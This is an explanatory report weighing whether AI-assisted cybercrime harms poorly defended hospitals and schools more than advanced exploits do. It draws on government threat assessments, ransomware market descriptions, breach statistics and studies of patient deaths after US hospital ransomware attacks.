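# Whether AI help for cybercrime does most harm at poorly defended institutions

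## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Cybercrime is crime against computer systems and the data they hold, usually for money. A common form is ransomware, software that locks an organisation's systems until the organisation pays. Attackers often also threaten to publish stolen data. Criminals have begun to use AI models. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), a government threat assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists the uses that the NCSC considered almost certain by 2027: researching victims, looking for software flaws, writing deceptive messages, producing simple malware and sorting stolen data. Researchers and officials disagree about where the added harm falls.

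One view is that AI does most harm at poorly defended institutions, because it lets people with little skill attack hospitals, schools and water utilities that run old software and employ hardly any security staff. Unskilled criminals could already buy most of what they needed, however, so the rival view is that AI saves them some trouble but adds more harm through advanced exploits. These are attacks that rely on a previously unknown flaw, or on skill that only a few expert teams had until recently. One such attack can reach a very large number of organisations at once.

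Official assessments tend to contain both views. The NCSC expected the most significant development to come from AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of flaws, which favours the rival view. It also expected AI tools to help novices, though from a low base, and forecast a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large proportion that do not. A year later, the cyber security chiefs of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) wrote that AI both lowers barriers for malicious actors and makes attacks faster and more complex (*Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, 2026, published by New Zealand's NCSC).

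### The argument from scarce attackers

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, give the fullest academic case for the first view. They call the exposed organisations "trailing-edge", meaning that they depend on old software, understaff their security teams and install fixes late. Such firms are common. They cite British government figures showing that 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

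Neglecting security on this scale made some sense. Attacks took skilled human work, trained attackers were far fewer than vulnerable firms, and the police sometimes caught the attackers. A firm with poor security could reasonably expect that nobody would bother with it. *Offense at Scale*, by the AI security company Irregular, calls this "attacker scarcity". A software company of 50 people, for example, escapes expert intruders because they have better targets, regardless of its defences.

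Murphy and Stone expect AI to end the scarcity in three ways. Attackers can have a model run an attack, so one person can pursue many victims. People without training in computing can take part in attacks. And investigators lose the clues they have used to trace attackers, such as reused code and regular working hours, so the threat of prosecution deters fewer people. Murphy and Stone also consider the objection that criminals have deliberately held back for fear of provoking a government. They answer that a larger group of attackers will find it harder to coordinate restraint, and that attackers misjudge the damage anyway. For example, the alleged culprits in the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said they had not meant to cause the shortages that followed.

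Murphy and Stone argue from incentives, and their two main cases date from 2017, well before the current models. In the second half of their argument, they think AI will turn newly announced flaws into working attacks faster than slow organisations can install the fixes. This is closer to the rival view, because AI would be helping to build exploits as much as to recruit attackers.

### The terms of the comparison

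Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the tools already available without it. A beginner who gets into a school's network with a chatbot's help has had no uplift if a rented kit would have worked just as well. Researchers can observe uplift in an experiment, as Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) did in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They gave AI to half of a group of novices and technically trained people and withheld it from the rest. Marginal harm is the harm that happens with AI minus the harm that would have happened without it. Nobody can observe it directly, because the second amount is hypothetical.

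A low-skill attacker is someone who could not carry out an intrusion without ready-made tools, hired services or AI help. Such attackers existed before AI. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier recalls the "script kiddies" who ran tools that others had written and knew very little about computers. AI now lets them do more. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, note that unskilled attackers used to need code from better programmers even to exploit a known flaw. By April 2026 an AI agent (a model that acts in a loop, using the results of each action to choose the next) could write and run that code on demand. The AI developer Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that the ability to orchestrate an operation,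 rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk from low-risk actors.

A weakly defended institution is an organisation with old or unpatched systems, few security staff and little monitoring. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls sectors of this kind "target rich, cyber poor". In *Target Rich, Cyber Poor*, it applies the phrase to hospitals, schools and water utilities, which it believes remain at elevated risk despite new investment because adversaries regard them as highly profitable.

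An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. The flaw is called a zero-day until the software's maker issues a fix. After that it is a known flaw, and it threatens only those who have not installed the fix. An advanced exploit can therefore remain useful long after experts find the flaw and the maker fixes it, because criminals who could never have found the flaw themselves can use it against anyone slow to update.

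### What a beginner could already buy

How much AI adds to cybercrime depends on what criminals could already buy. The NCSC's *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), a joint paper with the National Crime Agency, describes a trade in which different people supply different stages of one attack. Some collect passwords from infected computers and sell them in bulk, typically for under $100 each. Access brokers buy the passwords, test which still work, estimate the size and wealth of the organisation each one belongs to, and resell the promising ones for thousands of dollars. Others write the ransomware and rent it to affiliates, who carry out the attack.

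Ransomware is cheap. One seller listed the code of an older strain for as little as $2,000, and other strains have leaked and are available for free. Small groups with low skill tend to get their code in these ways, though they are less likely to extract large ransoms from big companies. The most common arrangement is a rental service. The makers provide a web portal, usually with a channel for negotiating with victims and a site for publishing stolen data, and they keep a share of each ransom. Tom Tugendhat, then Britain's security minister, wrote in the foreword to the 2023 paper that attackers no longer needed advanced computing knowledge because of such services, but he did not mention AI.

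The trade has grown since. In *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), Europol, the European Union's police agency, counts more than 120 ransomware brands active in 2025. Public rental programmes "allow almost anyone to sign up", and Qilin, a dominant brand that year, lets affiliates keep 80 to 85% of the payment. Europol distinguishes these from semi-closed groups, which seek out skilled people they trust, and closed groups, which build their own tools and carry out the whole attack themselves.

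Both sides can use these facts. If almost anyone can sign up, the barrier that AI is supposed to remove was already low. But the affiliates' large share suggests that they provide something money could not easily buy. The NCSC attributes the share to their growing skill and the larger portion of the work they do, since someone still has to turn a stolen password into control of a whole network. AI would help beginners a good deal if it did that work, but only slightly if it mainly wrote better emails.

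### Counting the harm that AI adds

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, warn against inferring how much harm a model causes directly from what it can do. One of their examples is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models write such messages well, yet FBI figures showed no notable rise in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. A separate count dropped suddenly in 2023, when a free provider of web addresses shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda think this suggests that writing the emails was never what limited phishing. They acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools.

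Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, deal with this by splitting harm into four factors that experts can estimate separately:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Marginal harm is the value of this product with AI minus its value without AI. AI can raise any of the factors, and a rise in one multiplies the effect of a rise in another. The numbers below are invented, with the first two factors combined into attempts per year.

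| Invented case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak targets, without AI | 1,000 | 2% | 1 unit | 20 units |
| Weak targets, with AI | 2,000 | 3% | 1 unit | 60 units |
| Advanced attacks, without AI | 2 | 10% | 500 units | 100 units |
| Advanced attacks, with AI | 2 | 15% | 500 units | 150 units |

AI adds 40 units of harm at the weak targets and 50 through advanced attacks. The rival view is therefore right in this case, even though harm at the weak targets has tripled and harm from advanced attacks has risen by only half. If each advanced success causes 300 units of harm instead of 500, the advanced total goes from 60 to 90, so AI adds only 30 units there and does more added harm at the weak targets. The break-even point is 400 units per success. The two versions differ only in their estimate of how bad a rare event would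 be, with the same attackers, AI and defences in both.

An increase in successful attacks on weak targets is also easier to detect than an increase in successful advanced attacks. In the example, successes against weak targets rise from 20 a year to 60, which anyone who keeps records would notice. Advanced successes rise from two in ten years to three, and even with a decade of perfect records, no one could distinguish that increase from chance. A shortage of observed catastrophes is therefore weak evidence against the rival view.

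In practice, the factors will not change this neatly. New criminals may be less skilled than existing ones, so attempts may rise while the average chance of success falls. Defenders also use AI. Even an attack that clearly used AI adds nothing to total harm if the same criminal would have done the same damage to the same victim without it.

### Three parts that evidence can test

The claim about poorly defended institutions has three parts: AI helps the least skilled attackers most, the extra attacks hit these institutions, and the harm there is large. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true.

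An experiment can test the first statement if it includes skilled people as well as beginners. Testing the second requires knowing who the victims are and whether they would have been victims anyway. The NCSC's 2023 paper gives some reason to expect poorly defended victims. Most criminals take whatever access turns up rather than choosing a victim in advance, and they usually succeed because of poor basic security. But brokers then sort the victims by how much each is worth, which shifts the extra attacks towards richer firms. Testing the third requires records of what followed an attack, as in the studies of patient deaths at US hospitals hit by ransomware.

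All three could be true and the claim still wrong, because "most" is a comparison and advanced exploits might add more harm. Hospital records alone cannot show which adds more. Some researchers try to make the comparison with quantified risk models, which put different kinds of attack on one scale.

The skill of the attacker and the strength of the target are separate questions, and capable groups routinely attack weak targets. The NCSC reports that Vice Society, which ran its own attacks and kept its ransomware off the criminal market, repeatedly hit the education sector. The American Hospital Association (2026) expects organised ransomware groups, particularly Russian-speaking ones, to keep attacking hospitals' suppliers, since one successful attack can disrupt many hospitals. Large institutions can also be breached through known flaws. Murphy and Stone recount that the Chinese state hackers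 who took records on about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax in 2017 got in through a flaw that had been public for two months.

Another possible outcome fits neither view neatly. If AI relieves the shortage of expert time that Irregular describes, experienced gangs may start attacking small hospitals and schools that were never worth the effort before. The harm would then fall on poorly defended institutions, consistent with the claim. But because unskilled attackers would play little part in it, keeping AI away from beginners would not prevent it.

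"Most harm" can mean the most deaths, the most money lost, the most people affected or the worst single event. Murray and colleagues measure harm from cyberattacks in US dollars, which allows different kinds of attack to be compared but includes a patient's death only to the extent that someone assigns it a dollar value. The total also depends on which losses are counted. WannaCry, a self-spreading attack of 2017, caused more than $4 billion in losses, by Murphy and Stone's account, while its victims paid about $250,000 in ransom, so counting only ransoms would have missed nearly all of the harm. By number of people affected, the Equifax theft far outranks an attack that closes one hospital for a week, though it interrupted nobody's treatment. Counting deaths directs attention to hospitals, where the loss of computers can delay urgent care. Counting only the worst event almost automatically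 favours advanced exploits, because it ignores how seldom they succeed.

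## US hospitals hit by ransomware, 2016 to 2021

Most of what researchers know about deaths after cyberattacks comes from American hospitals. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay 2026, *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*) measured what happened to patients when ransomware struck their hospital between 2016 and 2021. An earlier manuscript with the same title (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) has lower estimates of the effect on deaths, and figures from both versions still circulate.

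There was reason beforehand to doubt that ransomware attacks on hospitals would kill patients. Health economists have often found that American hospitals give people more treatment than is good for them. One study that McGlave and colleagues cite examined heart patients admitted during national cardiology conferences, when fewer senior doctors were at work. These patients were less likely to get intensive treatment and no more likely to die. On that evidence, a hospital that gave less treatment for a week because its computers were down might do little harm.

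### The attack records

Nobody had a full list of attacks, so the team built a database that combines data from HackNotice, a company that monitors security threats, with the breach reports that health care providers must file with the US health department. The team then searched news coverage and public statements for signs of disruption, such as cancelled operations or diverted ambulances.

The list contains 374 attacks on health care providers. The annual number rose from 43 in 2016 to 91 in 2021, and 44% of the attacks disrupted care, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Only 74 of the attacks hit hospitals, but they affected 163 hospitals, about 4% of the US total, because one intrusion can disable a whole chain. The true number of attacks is higher because, according to the health care technology company Paubox, no rule requires a provider to report an attack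 that does not trigger a breach notification.

The researchers linked these records to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for Americans over 65 and some younger disabled people. They used only "fee-for-service" claims, for which the government pays hospitals directly instead of paying a private insurer to cover the patient. Each claim shows when a stay began and ended and whether the patient left alive.

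### How the comparison works

Attacked hospitals already differed from other hospitals, so comparing their death rates would be misleading. In 2019, 3.1% of Medicare inpatients died in hospital at the attacked hospitals, against 2.6% at other hospitals in the same states. Neprash and colleagues instead relied on the timing of attacks, because a hospital cannot foresee which week it will be attacked, even if criminals prefer certain hospitals. They found that none of the previous week's admissions, revenue, mix of patients or death rate predicted when an attack came.

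To estimate what would have happened without an attack, they used two comparison groups. The first was hospitals in the same state but in a different referral region, meaning a different local market for hospital care. This left out immediate neighbours, which are affected by the attack too because they take the patients the attacked hospital turns away. The second was hospitals that were themselves attacked at least five weeks later. These are a fairer comparison in one respect, because they are also the kind of hospital that gets attacked. But there were fewer of them, because most of the attacks came in 2020 and 2021, near the end of the data.

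The main analysis of deaths covers only patients who were already in hospital on the day staff discovered the attack. During an attack, a hospital diverts ambulances and changes which patients it accepts, so a higher death rate among new arrivals could just mean that they were sicker. These changes could not affect who had already been admitted.

The team compared these patients with people whose stays had begun in the previous five weeks and had ended before the attack. That creates another problem. Anyone still in bed on a given date tends to have had a longer stay and a worse illness than someone who has already gone home, with or without ransomware. The solution is to measure the same gap at the control hospitals, using the same date, and subtract it:

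effect of attack = gap in deaths at attacked hospitals − gap in deaths at control hospitals

The published appendix gives the results before adjustment for patients' age or illness. At control hospitals in the same state, patients still in hospital on the attack date were 2.77 percentage points more likely to die there than patients whose stays had ended. At attacked hospitals the gap was 3.95 points. The difference of 1.18 points is the estimated effect of the attack, and it rises only slightly, to 1.27 points, after adjustment for the patients' characteristics.

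The method assumes that the two gaps would have been equal without the attack. This may not hold, because the attacked hospitals were already busier and had higher death rates, and their long-stay patients may ordinarily be sicker than those elsewhere. Comparing them with hospitals attacked later partly addresses this concern, since those hospitals are more similar to them and the resulting estimate is slightly higher.

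### What happened to patients

Hospitals treated 17 to 24% fewer Medicare patients in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the article's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The manuscript gives a nearly identical range and adds that the number of emergency patients arriving by ambulance fell by 26% and outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44%. The number of clinical staff at work did not change, but they often lacked the records and machines they normally used.

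Among patients already admitted when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38%, from about four in a hundred to about five. The published increase is 1.27 percentage points on a base of 3.74% when the controls are hospitals in the same state, and 1.40 points on a base of 3.64% when they are hospitals attacked later.

| Version and group of patients | Control hospitals | Rise in hospital deaths (points) | Relative rise |
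|---|---|---|---|
| Article, already admitted | Same state, matched | 1.27 | 34% |
| Article, already admitted | Later victims | 1.40 | 38% |
| Manuscript, already admitted | Same state | 0.77 (P = 0.07) | 21% |
| Manuscript, already admitted | Later victims | 1.2 | 36% |
| Manuscript, 31 most severe attacks | Both | 1.28 to 1.87 | 36 to 55% |
| Manuscript, Black patients | Both | 2.20 to 2.27 | 62 to 73% |
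| Manuscript, admitted in the first week | Both | 0.43 to 0.54 | 13 to 15% |

The manuscript and the article differ most where the controls come from the same state. The manuscript's estimate of 0.77 points narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. If attacks had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. For the article, the researchers narrowed this control group to hospitals matched to the attacked ones, and the estimate rose to 1.27 points with much stronger statistical support. Matching is a sensible improvement, but a result that depends this much on the choice of controls is less precise than "34 to 38%" suggests. That range covers only the difference between the two control groups. The standard errors in the appendix imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points and 0.5 to 2.3 points, so the true relative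 increase could be as low as 11% or above 60%.

Neprash and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the two largest attacks, on Universal Health Services and Hackensack. The estimates fell only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, so the result does not depend on those two attacks. The estimates are less certain because they cover fewer patients, and the lower one no longer meets the usual standard for statistical significance.

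All of these estimates at least point in the same direction. Deaths rose more in the 31 attacks classed as most severe because news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, as one would expect if the attacks were the cause. The larger increase for Black patients fits earlier studies, which found that they suffer more than white patients when hospitals are under strain. The results for both groups come from the manuscript. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, reports that the published article found larger effects in intensive care and among patients with several illnesses.

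### Extra deaths or earlier ones

A patient who dies in hospital during an attack might otherwise have died at home two weeks later. The manuscript also counts deaths within 30 days, which provides some evidence on this. If attacks killed people who would otherwise have lived for months or years, deaths within 30 days should have risen by about as much as deaths in hospital. McGlave and colleagues found no such rise. Their estimates were 0.17 points with the same-state controls and 0.29 points with the later victims, neither distinguishable from zero.

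One explanation is that the attacks hastened deaths that were only days or weeks away. Another is that hospitals without working records were slower to send dying patients home or to a hospice, so more of them died on the ward without any rise in total deaths. In that case, the harm would be distress and poor care rather than lost life.

The test is too weak to decide, however. The standard errors are about 0.5 points, so the 95% intervals run from about −0.8 to +1.2 points and from −0.8 to +1.4. Both intervals include zero, and both also include the entire rise in hospital deaths. The 30-day estimates, including those for the severe attacks, are all positive and equal to between a fifth and just over a quarter of the corresponding rise in hospital deaths. If one took them at face value, around a quarter of the additional hospital deaths would be of people who would otherwise have survived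 the month. That is a guess from noisy numbers, and the four estimates use overlapping patients, so their agreement means little. (The manuscript is also inconsistent about whether the 30 days begin at admission or at discharge.)

However, a 30-day count misses some harm. A cancelled scan can delay a cancer diagnosis by months, and no study of hospital deaths would detect that.

### Which patients and which hospitals

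The data cover only people with fee-for-service Medicare, which leaves out children, most working-age adults and older people on private plans. Some of them presumably also died because of attacks, so the count of Medicare deaths understates the total. The percentage increase may not apply to them, though, because younger patients start from a much lower risk. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported this gap in the data when the first results came out in October 2023, and noted that the findings were still in peer review.

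The attacked hospitals tended to be larger than the unattacked ones, which fits poorly with the view that the smallest institutions suffer most. In the published appendix, attacked hospitals averaged 3,334 Medicare admissions a year, against 2,275 at all the unattacked hospitals in the same states and other regions. Only 7% of the attacked hospitals were Critical Access Hospitals, a federal category for small and mostly rural hospitals, compared with 28% of the unattacked ones. A related study by the same team covers 43 rural and 117 urban hospitals that were attacked. According to a summary by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, it found that attacks are more likely in urban areas.

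Size is a poor measure of defence, however. McGlave and colleagues write that attackers generally enter through deceptive emails or known flaws in common software, and that both methods have worked on hospitals because staff are busy and updates come late. Hospitals with these problems are weakly defended regardless of size. The list may also miss more small cases than large ones, since an attack on a rural clinic attracts less news coverage than one on a hospital chain.

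A rural attack may be at least as harmful to the people it affects as an urban one. Straw and colleagues report from the same rural study that the closest unattacked hospital was four to seven times further away, in distance and travel time, for rural victims than for urban ones. In July 2026 the team received $2.4 million from the National Institutes of Health to study the long-term effects of ransomware attacks on rural hospitals and on "safety-net" hospitals, which serve many poor patients. McDill (2026), in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*, calls it the first study of these effects.

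The study does not sort the attackers by skill. Ransomware rental services were already common in those years, but the study cites leaked documents showing that large groups such as Trickbot deliberately targeted health care during the pandemic. Organised professionals therefore caused some of the harm.

### Hospitals nearby

When a hospital turns ambulances away, the patients go to other hospitals. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied the effect on those hospitals in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*. On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit a San Diego system with four hospitals and about a quarter of the county's inpatients, causing four weeks of disruption. NPR (2023) identified the system as Scripps, which said it had taken its network down to prevent further damage. Dameff and his co-authors worked at an unaffected neighbouring system.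 At its two emergency departments, they compared the four weeks before the attack with the four weeks of disruption and the four weeks after.

| Neighbouring emergency departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average visits a day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment room (minutes) | 21 | 31 | 23 |
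| Stroke alerts | 59 | 103 | 65 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

A stroke alert summons a specialist team, because treatment works only in the first hours. Alerts rose by three quarters and confirmed strokes more than doubled. Stroke patients did not wait longer for treatment, even though conditions in the waiting room worsened. The median time to a brain scan was 18 minutes during the attack and 19 before it. The study did not measure deaths, and it had no comparison group, so other changes in San Diego that May could explain part of the increase.

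A second team, Pham and colleagues, studied cardiac arrests at hospitals next to one under attack. According to Straw and colleagues' description of the study, among patients whose arrest happened outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The fall is large, but there were probably very few such patients (one survivor among 22 would be 4.5%).

In contrast, McGlave and colleagues found in national data that nearby hospitals absorbed almost all of the displaced emergency patients, with no increase in deaths among people already in those hospitals or among those who arrived in the first week. In the published appendix, the estimated increase across all hospitals in the same region is 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These findings are compatible with the cardiac arrest study because arrests are a very small share of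 admissions, so much worse outcomes for those patients would hardly change the average. Anyone who died on a longer ambulance journey would also not be counted as an admitted patient. For the nearest neighbouring hospital, where the strain would probably be greatest, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of 0.9 points.

Rahi Abouk and David Powell studied eight disruptive attacks on 15 Californian hospitals between 2014 and 2020. Emergency visits and admissions at the attacked hospitals fell by about 8% in the first week and later by about 16%, according to Medical Xpress (2024). *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware* reports that both took up to eight weeks to return to normal, and that emergency visits at nearby hospitals were up by 7% in the third week. A longer recovery than the three weeks in the national study is to be expected, because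 Abouk and Powell included only attacks that disrupted care.

### Other outcome studies and individual deaths

Few other studies measure outcomes. Of the 59 that Straw and colleagues reviewed, 40 are qualitative, often staff accounts of what went wrong. The reviewers could not combine the results into one estimate because the studies measured such different things. One of the more recent is a 2026 paper on the attack that disabled Ireland's health service in 2021. The rate of hospital-acquired pressure sores among hip fracture patients increased from 2.1% before the attack to 3.1% afterwards.

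Some studies found no harm to patients. One compared years with and without a ransomware attack at a trauma hospital and found no difference in deaths or length of stay, though a few weeks of worse outcomes would be hard to detect in a full year of data. Another found no rise in deaths in English hospitals during the week of WannaCry, which ended within a day. Medical errors are also likely to be undercounted, because staff usually report them through the hospital's computers, so an attack tends to disable the reporting system too.

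Attributing a particular death to an attack is harder than finding a rise in the death rate. The best-known American case concerns an Alabama hospital that lost its computers for eight days in 2019. A lawsuit alleged that staff missed signs of distress in a baby's heartbeat because the monitors were unavailable. The baby died nine months later. The hospital denied responsibility and the parties settled out of court, according to SecureWorld (2024).

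The evidence is firmer for the 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratory services for London hospitals. Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 cases of patient harm, from cancelled transfusions and operations, and one confirmed death. Several hospitals depended on Synnovis for blood tests, so the attackers, who used the Qilin rental service, could disrupt care without breaking into any hospital.

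### Deaths per attack

Comparing hospital attacks with other cybercrime requires an estimate of the damage a typical attack does. News reports and security companies often repeat the estimate that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. ThreatDown's *Ransomware increases hospital deaths significantly* quotes the researchers' statement of it, and Paubox attributes it to an earlier working version of the study.

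The manuscript gives rates but no total. The range of 42 to 67 deaths seems to come from applying the estimates for the two control groups, 0.77 and 1.23 percentage points (the manuscript rounds the second to 1.2), to about 5,450 Medicare patients who were in attacked hospitals on the day of discovery. Straw and colleagues credit the published article with a newer estimate of 69 to 76 deaths, or about one a month. Dividing those totals by 1.27% and 1.40% gives almost exactly the same number of patients, so the newer figure is higher only because the estimated risk is higher.

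| Source of the rate | Medicare deaths, 2016–2021 | Deaths per attack (74 attacks) | Deaths in 20 more attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscript | 42–67 | 0.6–0.9 | 11–18 |
| Published article | 69–76 | 0.9–1.0 | 19–21 |

The published figures are the better guide, but their narrow range is misleading for the same reason as before. Using the 95% intervals, 20 more attacks would mean about 6 to 34 deaths. If only a quarter of those who died would otherwise have survived the month, the central figure would fall to about five.

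The projection assumes that the new attacks are about as severe as the old ones and reach about as many hospitals, and that hospitals are no better at working without computers than they were in 2021. It also assumes that the attacks do not coincide. Neighbouring hospitals could take diverted patients because they were working normally, so two attacks in one city in the same week might be much worse than two attacks a year apart. The total leaves out patients without fee-for-service Medicare and those who arrived after the attack began, among whom the manuscript reports a smaller rise in deaths.

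All 74 attacks happened before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the study doesn't measure the effect of AI. It supplies only one of the four factors in Murray and colleagues' formula, the damage per successful attack. Other evidence is needed to estimate whether AI will cause 20 more attacks on hospitals, two, or none. Twenty would be a large increase, since American hospitals suffered about 12 recorded attacks a year in this period. The attacks would also have to be additional, not just moved from one hospital to another of the same size.

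If AI lets beginners attack small hospitals that professionals used to ignore, the number of deaths will also depend on the size of those hospitals. The average attack reached 2.2 hospitals, each with about 33 Medicare patients already admitted, which works out to a little under half a death per hospital. If the risk to each patient were the same, an attack on a hospital with ten such patients would be expected to cause about 0.13 deaths. It would then take seven or eight attacks to cause one death among patients already admitted, or fewer if the distance to the next hospital made each attack more dangerous.

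## How well hospitals and schools are defended

The American hospitals that ransomware hit between 2016 and 2021 were larger than the rest, but nobody knows whether they were also worse defended. Testing whether weak security attracts attacks would require a measure of each organisation's defences and a rate of attack per organisation. Most published figures include neither. They are counts of known cases, which depend on how many organisations a sector contains and how many of them report attacks.

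### Counts by sector

The widest count comes from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Verizon, an American telecoms company, pools case records from almost a hundred contributors, including incident response firms, police forces and insurers. The latest records run from October 2024 to November 2025 and cover 145 countries. The report defines an "incident" as any event that damages, exposes or cuts off data or systems, and a "breach" as an incident in which someone unauthorised definitely obtained data. An attack that only knocks a website offline is therefore an incident but not a breach.

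| Sector | Incidents | Breaches | Breaches that began with a software flaw | Breaches involving a third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 3,627 | 2,713 | 38% | 61% |
| Finance and insurance | 3,809 | 1,300 | 22% | 34% |
| Health care | 1,492 | 1,438 | 20% | 32% |
| Education | 1,302 | 1,252 | 34% | 40% |
| All sectors | 31,861 | 22,625 | 31% | 48% |

Health care and education together had slightly fewer breaches than manufacturing alone. The numbers for hospitals and schools are lower still, because health care also includes doctors' offices and care homes, and education also includes universities and private training companies. Insiders caused about a fifth of the breaches in each sector. Staff mistakes, such as sending records to the wrong person, are a persistent cause of breaches in health care.

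In both health care and education, 96% of the incidents Verizon recorded were also breaches, against 34% in finance. This gap probably has more to do with which cases reach Verizon than with how often hospital and school defences fail. Hospital cases often become known because the law requires the hospital to announce a loss of data, while banks also record attacks in which nobody stole anything. The share is 99% for wholesale firms, which are not known for unusually weak defences. The data also can't show whether small institutions suffer more, because Verizon did not know the victim's size in 81% of education breaches and 66% of health care breaches.

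Health care stands out more clearly in American police figures. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints that victims chose to file online, including 3,611 about ransomware. According to the American Hospital Association (2026), 460 of these concerned health care, more than any other sector the US government classes as critical infrastructure. The next sector had 355. Health care ranked only third for data breaches, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare remains top cybercrime target* (2026).

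A year earlier, health care had 238 ransomware complaints and manufacturing had 258, according to the American Hospital Association (2025). Health care's complaints therefore nearly doubled over the following year, while the national total rose by 14%. Victims may have become more willing to report attacks, but there is no obvious reason why hospitals and clinics would have changed so much more than everyone else. Schools have no separate figure because the government counts them under "government facilities".

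The FBI's loss figures are a poor measure of harm. Reported ransomware losses came to $32 million, or about $9,000 per complaint. The FBI says this total normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and outside help with repairs, and that some victims report no loss at all. One 90-bed hospital in Oregon spent $10 million recovering from a single attack.

### Who has to report

Verizon warns that differences in reporting rules and outside scrutiny affect how each sector appears in its tables. US hospitals must tell the health department about any breach affecting 500 or more patients, and the department publishes a list of these breaches. Public schools answer to parents and elected boards, and can hardly hide a week-long closure. A privately owned factory that loses a week's production but no personal data often does not have to tell the public.

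Because private firms keep some attacks quiet, hospitals and schools look more heavily attacked, relative to those firms, than they are. The size of this bias is unknown because there is no list of the undisclosed attacks. Public notices of attacks also tend to omit whether poor security was to blame. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an American non-profit that collects these notices, found that they rarely explained precisely how the attackers got in.

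### Attack rates in British education

A random survey avoids much of this problem, because it also reaches organisations that had no incident or told nobody about one. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), interviewers for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) telephoned 273 primary schools, 222 secondary schools, 33 further education colleges and 49 universities, all publicly funded. Fieldwork ended in December 2025, before AI carried out much of the 2026 attack on UK schools.

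DSIT reports ransomware and damage only as percentages of the institutions that had noticed a breach or attack. Multiplying these by the percentage that had noticed one gives a rate for all institutions. For example, 73% of secondary schools had noticed a breach or attack and 6% of those reported ransomware, so about 4% of all secondary schools reported ransomware. The table combines colleges and universities.

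| Share of all institutions in a year | Any breach or attack | Ransomware | Harm to systems | Two-factor login | Policy to install updates within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary schools | 49% | 0% | 6% | 89% | 45% |
| Secondary schools | 73% | 4% | 15% | 86% | 62% |
| Colleges and universities | 94% | 13% | 46% | 96% | 79% |
| Businesses | 43% | 1% | 8% | 47% | 34% |

The first column is the most likely to appear in headlines but the least informative, because a fraudulent email that a filter blocked can count as an attack. At least nine in ten of the affected schools reported phishing. "Harm to systems" is closer to a measure of serious disruption, but it is still broad. Among colleges and universities that had noticed an attack, 23% found criminals using their accounts or systems, 16% had websites or online services slowed or taken down, and 14% lost access to files or networks.

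On these figures, secondary schools encountered ransomware about three times as often as businesses, and colleges and universities about ten times as often. But only roughly ten secondary schools and eleven colleges or universities in the survey encountered it, so the true rate for secondary schools could be from about 2% to 8%. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* criticises DSIT for not making this kind of uncertainty clear enough.

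The comparison with businesses is also rather unfair, because most British businesses have fewer than ten staff. A secondary school has far more people for a criminal to deceive. It is also more likely to notice when one of them is deceived, and so to report the attack, because 92% of secondary schools in the survey monitored what users did on their systems, against 33% of businesses.

### Whether their defences are weaker

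On paper, British schools are better protected than the average business. They are much more likely to use two-factor login and more likely to have a policy of installing updates promptly. DSIT found that only 14% of primary schools and 23% of secondary schools had acted in all ten areas of the government's security guidance, compared with 3% of all businesses. The figure was 30% for large businesses and 45% for universities.

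Among the educational institutions in the survey, colleges and universities rank highest on nearly every measure of protection, but they also report the most attacks and by far the most ransomware and damage. Primary schools rank near the bottom for protection and reported no ransomware. Size probably explains much of this, since a university has more users, more data worth stealing and more staff to notice an intrusion. Weak security may still make an attack easier once someone has chosen a target, but the survey doesn't support the idea that it determines who gets attacked.

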